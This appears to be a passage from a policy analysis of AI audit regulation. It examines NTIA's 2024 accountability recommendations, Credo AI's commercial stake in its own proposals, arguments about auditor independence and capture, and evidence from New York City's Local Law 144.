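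Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan. Under it, independent technical experts would review AI models at industry's expense, and government agencies and national laboratories would help design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The administration had not decided which tests it wanted, who would pay or what role the Commission would play. A body like this could receive the confidential disclosures Credo AI described, but it would not be the independent federal agency the company had asked government to consider. If it tested only for dangers like cyberattacks and biological threats, it would also miss the model that marks down medical gaps.

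The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would rely on independent organisations to verify AI systems. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* favours a narrower law, with federal standards only for cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control over AI. It also calls on Congress to restrain the executive branch, which used export controls to impose what Brookings calls a "kill switch" in a case involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brookings argues that a new law would achieve little if the administration could bypass it this way.

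## Third-party audits and Credo AI's commercial interest

A public watchdog could test only some AI systems, so private auditors would do much of the checking. Credo AI's position on third-party audits is hard to establish because it does not ask for them in any of the passages NTIA quoted from its filing. The closest passage is on page 6, which Goodman cited when she wrote that weak standards make audits less useful. Both supporters and opponents of mandatory audits can use that point, either to argue for finishing the standards sooner or to argue for delaying the mandate.

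Singh did not ask for third-party audits in her Senate statement either. She wanted impact assessments, regular reports on how companies govern their AI, and standard evaluations to support an "assurance ecosystem". She also wanted assessors to consult the organisation building a system about which performance metrics were acceptable. This makes sense because the developer knows the system best, as long as the developer does not make the final choice.

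### What makes an audit independent

An employer that checks its own applicant-ranking tool with Credo AI's software has not audited it, but other arrangements come closer.

| Who does the work | Who reaches the conclusion | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's staff, using Credo AI's software | The employer | Self-assessment |
| Credo AI's staff, who choose the tests and write up the results for a fee | Credo AI, on its customer's behalf | Contracted review |
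| An outside auditor, who reads the records in the software and runs further tests | The auditor | Third-party audit, if the auditor has no other stake in the employer or the tool |

Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC call work by contracted vendors "second-party" auditing and distrust it almost as much as internal auditing. But the client usually pays a third-party auditor too, so payment alone does not distinguish the two. An independent auditor must apply criteria the client did not choose and be free to publish conclusions the client dislikes.

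Some laws go further and cover the other services an auditor sells. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms, and its rules on independence cover services the auditor provided to the platform in the previous 12 months. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on company accounts, bars auditors from designing the financial record-keeping systems of the companies they audit. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, wanted AI audits to use that law's definition of independence. Under a similar rule, Credo AI probably could not audit a customer that kept its AI records in Credo AI's software. If Credo AI found the records unreliable, it would be criticising its own product and might lose a subscriber.

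Goodman nevertheless listed the websites of Credo AI and the auditing firms ORCAA and Eticas as examples of auditors using measurement methods in the field. But in Credo AI's comments to NIST, Davidson (2021) called the company a startup that helps organisations build ethical AI. Singh called it a governance startup whose software helps businesses measure, monitor and manage risks, and *Navrina Singh*, the World Economic Forum's profile of her, adds "advisory services". None of these descriptions calls Credo AI an auditor. Goodman's footnote is weak evidence that the company was an auditor, because it links to the company's home page and not to an audit.

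### The case for requiring audits

The simplest argument for outside auditors is that companies judge their own products leniently. The engineering association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest".

Outsiders can also check a seller's claims. If a seller advertises that its tool predicts job performance, an auditor can compare the tool's rankings with how recruits performed. Goodman liked this kind of audit because it tends to give a yes-or-no answer, and because consumer protection law already punishes false claims. However, a seller can make the test easier by claiming less. If it promises only that its tool ranks applicants consistently, the tool could pass while consistently marking down women. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) therefore called for audits to apply substantive criteria as well, whatever the seller claims.

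The other main argument is that demand for audits will create a supply of auditors. Protofect, another commenter, said companies had few incentives to commission external audits unless the law or their clients demanded them. A legal requirement would give accountants and engineers a reason to train for the work. NTIA called such requirements "forcing functions" that would help the field mature faster. The argument is plausible for the number of auditors but less convincing for the quality of audits, since a company that needs an audit only to satisfy the law may buy the cheapest one available.

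Both organizations that sell audits and organizations that don't supported audit rules. The accounting firm PwC wanted to require companies to disclose any third-party assurance or state that they had none, a rule that would bring PwC business. The AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, wanted mandatory audits because it did not trust companies to regulate themselves.

### Standards, cost and capture

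BSA objected that without common standards, audits would measure systems against different benchmarks and vary widely in quality. Even honest and competent auditors could disagree about a tool like Firm A's, which passed the four-fifths rule but overlooked many qualified women. The objection is strong against requiring audits for all AI, but weaker for uses where the law already sets a test. Auditors can also reduce the problem by publishing their methods.

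Cost was another complaint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while the Certification Working Group replied that costs were modest compared with what companies spend on development. Both can be right, because the burden depends on how much the system costs to develop. A $200,000 audit would add 0.4% to the cost of a $50 million system, but 20% to that of a $1 million one. Requiring the same audit for every system would therefore favour large developers.

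Goodman thought government could hold costs down by helping companies comply, sharing the work of writing audit standards, and letting auditors build on internal assessments. She also relayed a suggestion that auditors be allowed to ask specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data. This would also protect applicants' privacy, but an auditor who can ask only about race and gender will not discover that the tool marks applicants down for medical gaps.

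The hardest objection to answer is auditor capture. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that AI providers may avoid rigorous auditors and hire ones who perform "more superficial exercises". This can happen without bribery. If two auditors charge the same fee, but one tests the tool on disabled applicants and the other only calculates selection rates, a seller worried about the result will hire the second. The first will then have to relax its methods or lose business.

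Data & Society suggested paying for audits another way. For instance, a regulator could collect a fee from each seller and assign the auditor itself, which would remove the incentive directly. ForHumanity wanted auditors to be liable for false assurance. The Future Society, a non-profit, warned against moving all the liability to auditors, because this would assume they can detect risks nobody has seen before.

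Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" in 2023 for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system. Better auditors would help, but the research organisation GovAI told NTIA that only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced models, and that strict independence rules would exclude some of them. Goodman acknowledged that looser rules would bring in more auditors but might make the audits less effective.

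### NTIA's answer and its critics

NTIA accepted that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible, and that some requirements might have to start later. It expected the work on audit guidelines to include auditor certifications. It also wanted auditors to disclose their methods and the criteria by which they considered themselves independent.

NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) proposed that government fund education and sponsor competitions to build up the profession. It also proposed that government develop its own ability to evaluate AI, as a "backstop" against poor private audits. This is NTIA's best answer to capture, because a lax auditor takes a much bigger risk if a government laboratory might repeat the tests. But only Congress could provide the money and staff the laboratory would need.

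Alan Davidson, NTIA's head at the time, was firmer in public than the full report. He told reporters that government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", and gave systems that directly affect physical safety or health as examples, according to Roll Call. (Credo AI's website gives the same name as the author of its 2021 comments to NIST. The name alone does not show that they are the same person.)

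The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), criticised NTIA on the day its report came out. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), analyst Hodan Omaar argued that businesses should hire more AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. They probably do, but an employer can ignore a voluntary framework if it would rather not know about its tool's faults.

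### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some evidence of how an audit mandate works in practice. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Auditors must calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a result in which one group's selection rate is 70% of another's and keep using the tool, although it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

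The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, work for the employer or the seller, or have a financial interest in either. The rules would clearly exclude Credo AI if its staff had helped to build the tool, but it is less clear that they would exclude it for selling governance software to the employer.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues measured compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which each employer decides for itself. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that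 is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits in the sample reported ratios above the four-fifths threshold. The sample does not show whether this is because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results stopped using them, decided that the law did not apply to them, or did not publish their audits.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews by Lara Groves and colleagues with 16 experts and practitioners, helps explain the low numbers. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and sellers, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but they show that the city had created demand for audits without settling what it wanted from them.

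Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. New York's experience is therefore better evidence about a narrow, poorly enforced mandate than about mandatory audits in general. A regulator could fix several of the faults by deciding which tools are covered, keeping a public register of them and checking employers without waiting for complaints.

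### The audit market since 2025

More of the standards that BSA found lacking in 2023 now exist. In July 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies' AI management systems. These certificates show that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but a buyer could easily mistake one for proof that a particular hiring tool treats women fairly.

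Britain has tried to develop the market without a general audit mandate. Its government estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK, including 84 that specialised in it. In September 2025 it announced plans for a voluntary code of ethics for the profession, as a step towards certifying individual practitioners. There are clearly more sellers than at the time of NTIA's request, but the estimate does not measure how many are independent or do good work.

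Singapore has concentrated on connecting companies that build or use generative AI with specialist technical testers. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes a scheme for this that two Singaporean bodies launched in July 2025 after a pilot. The scheme also aims to inform testing standards and support a viable assurance market. Credo AI's sandbox, despite its similar name, was meant to protect companies while they tried out guidelines. Singapore's scheme gives testers the practice on real products that American auditors also needed.

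### How far Credo AI's proposals served its business

Almost any new duty to assess, document or disclose could bring Credo AI customers. But groups that don't sell governance software also supported versions of several of its proposals. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a "meta-agency" to set baseline rules for AI and lend its expertise to other regulators. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted developers of powerful models to obtain certification before release, a much heavier burden than the disclosures Credo AI suggested.

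| Proposal | How it could help sales | How it could hurt them | Views of groups with no such software to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Customers want help applying it | A free official list replaces some paid advice | Center for American Progress and AI Policy and Governance Working Group agreed |
| Better standards | Companies need records to show they comply | Clear standards need less interpreting | Global Partners Digital also saw a need for measurable standards |
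| Model disclosures to regulators and downstream developers, but not the public | Developers have more documents to produce | Less public pressure to produce good ones | Campaign for AI Safety wanted publication |
| Foundation model disclosures to government | Developers must document safety and governance | Few companies build such models | Center for AI Safety wanted more |
| Assurance sandbox with limited indemnity | Participants must record tests and fixes | Weaker penalties make compliance less urgent | Future of Privacy Forum proposed a sandbox; Global Partners Digital opposed liability waivers |
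| New agency or Cabinet-level post | Enforcement makes governance harder to neglect | The agency could publish free tools | Center for American Progress and the Boston and Chicago researchers saw value in a central body |

Credo AI's proposals to keep some disclosures from the public and to limit companies' indemnity risk had the least outside support. They would do little to sell its software directly, but they would suit the companies that buy it. Credo AI has an interest in rules that are strict enough to create demand for its software but still acceptable to its customers.

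Mandatory third-party audits would help Credo AI's sales because employers would need good records to show their auditors. But employers would have less money for software after paying an auditor, and a strict independence rule could stop Credo AI from selling both software and audits to the same customer. Its apparent preference for assessments and disclosures over audits is consistent with this commercial interest, but also with a sincere belief, shared by many others in 2023, that the audit field was not ready.

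One recommendation in Singh's Senate statement favoured the company more clearly. She wanted Congress to make businesses report the percentage they invest in AI safety and governance. An employer that spent 5% of its AI budget on governance software and ignored the warnings would look more responsible than one that spent 2% and retrained its tool. Spending is easy to report, but it measures effort rather than safety, and buying from Credo AI would improve the figure. In the same statement, she promoted Credo AI's "AI Trust Reports" as a way to provide the transparency she was asking Congress to require.

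A commercial interest like this is a good reason to look for what an adviser has left out, such as free templates, public disclosure or independent audits, and to give less weight to claims that only the adviser can check. Singh wrote that Credo AI had seen first-hand how assessments and disclosure encourage responsible practices, but she gave no figures, and customers who buy governance software may have been more careful to begin with. Readers don't have to trust Credo AI to judge the argument that buyers cannot compare assessments without shared categories, because they can test it on an example. The Chamber's estimate of audit costs deserves the same scrutiny, since its members would pay for the audits.

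Singh also sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, another of NTIA's sources. Goodman cited the committee's May 2023 report for the complaint that governments were proposing audit requirements without clear guidance, and NTIA cited it again in favour of using government procurement to promote trustworthy AI. Singh was only one member, but the committee's views are still not fully independent support for her company's similar views.
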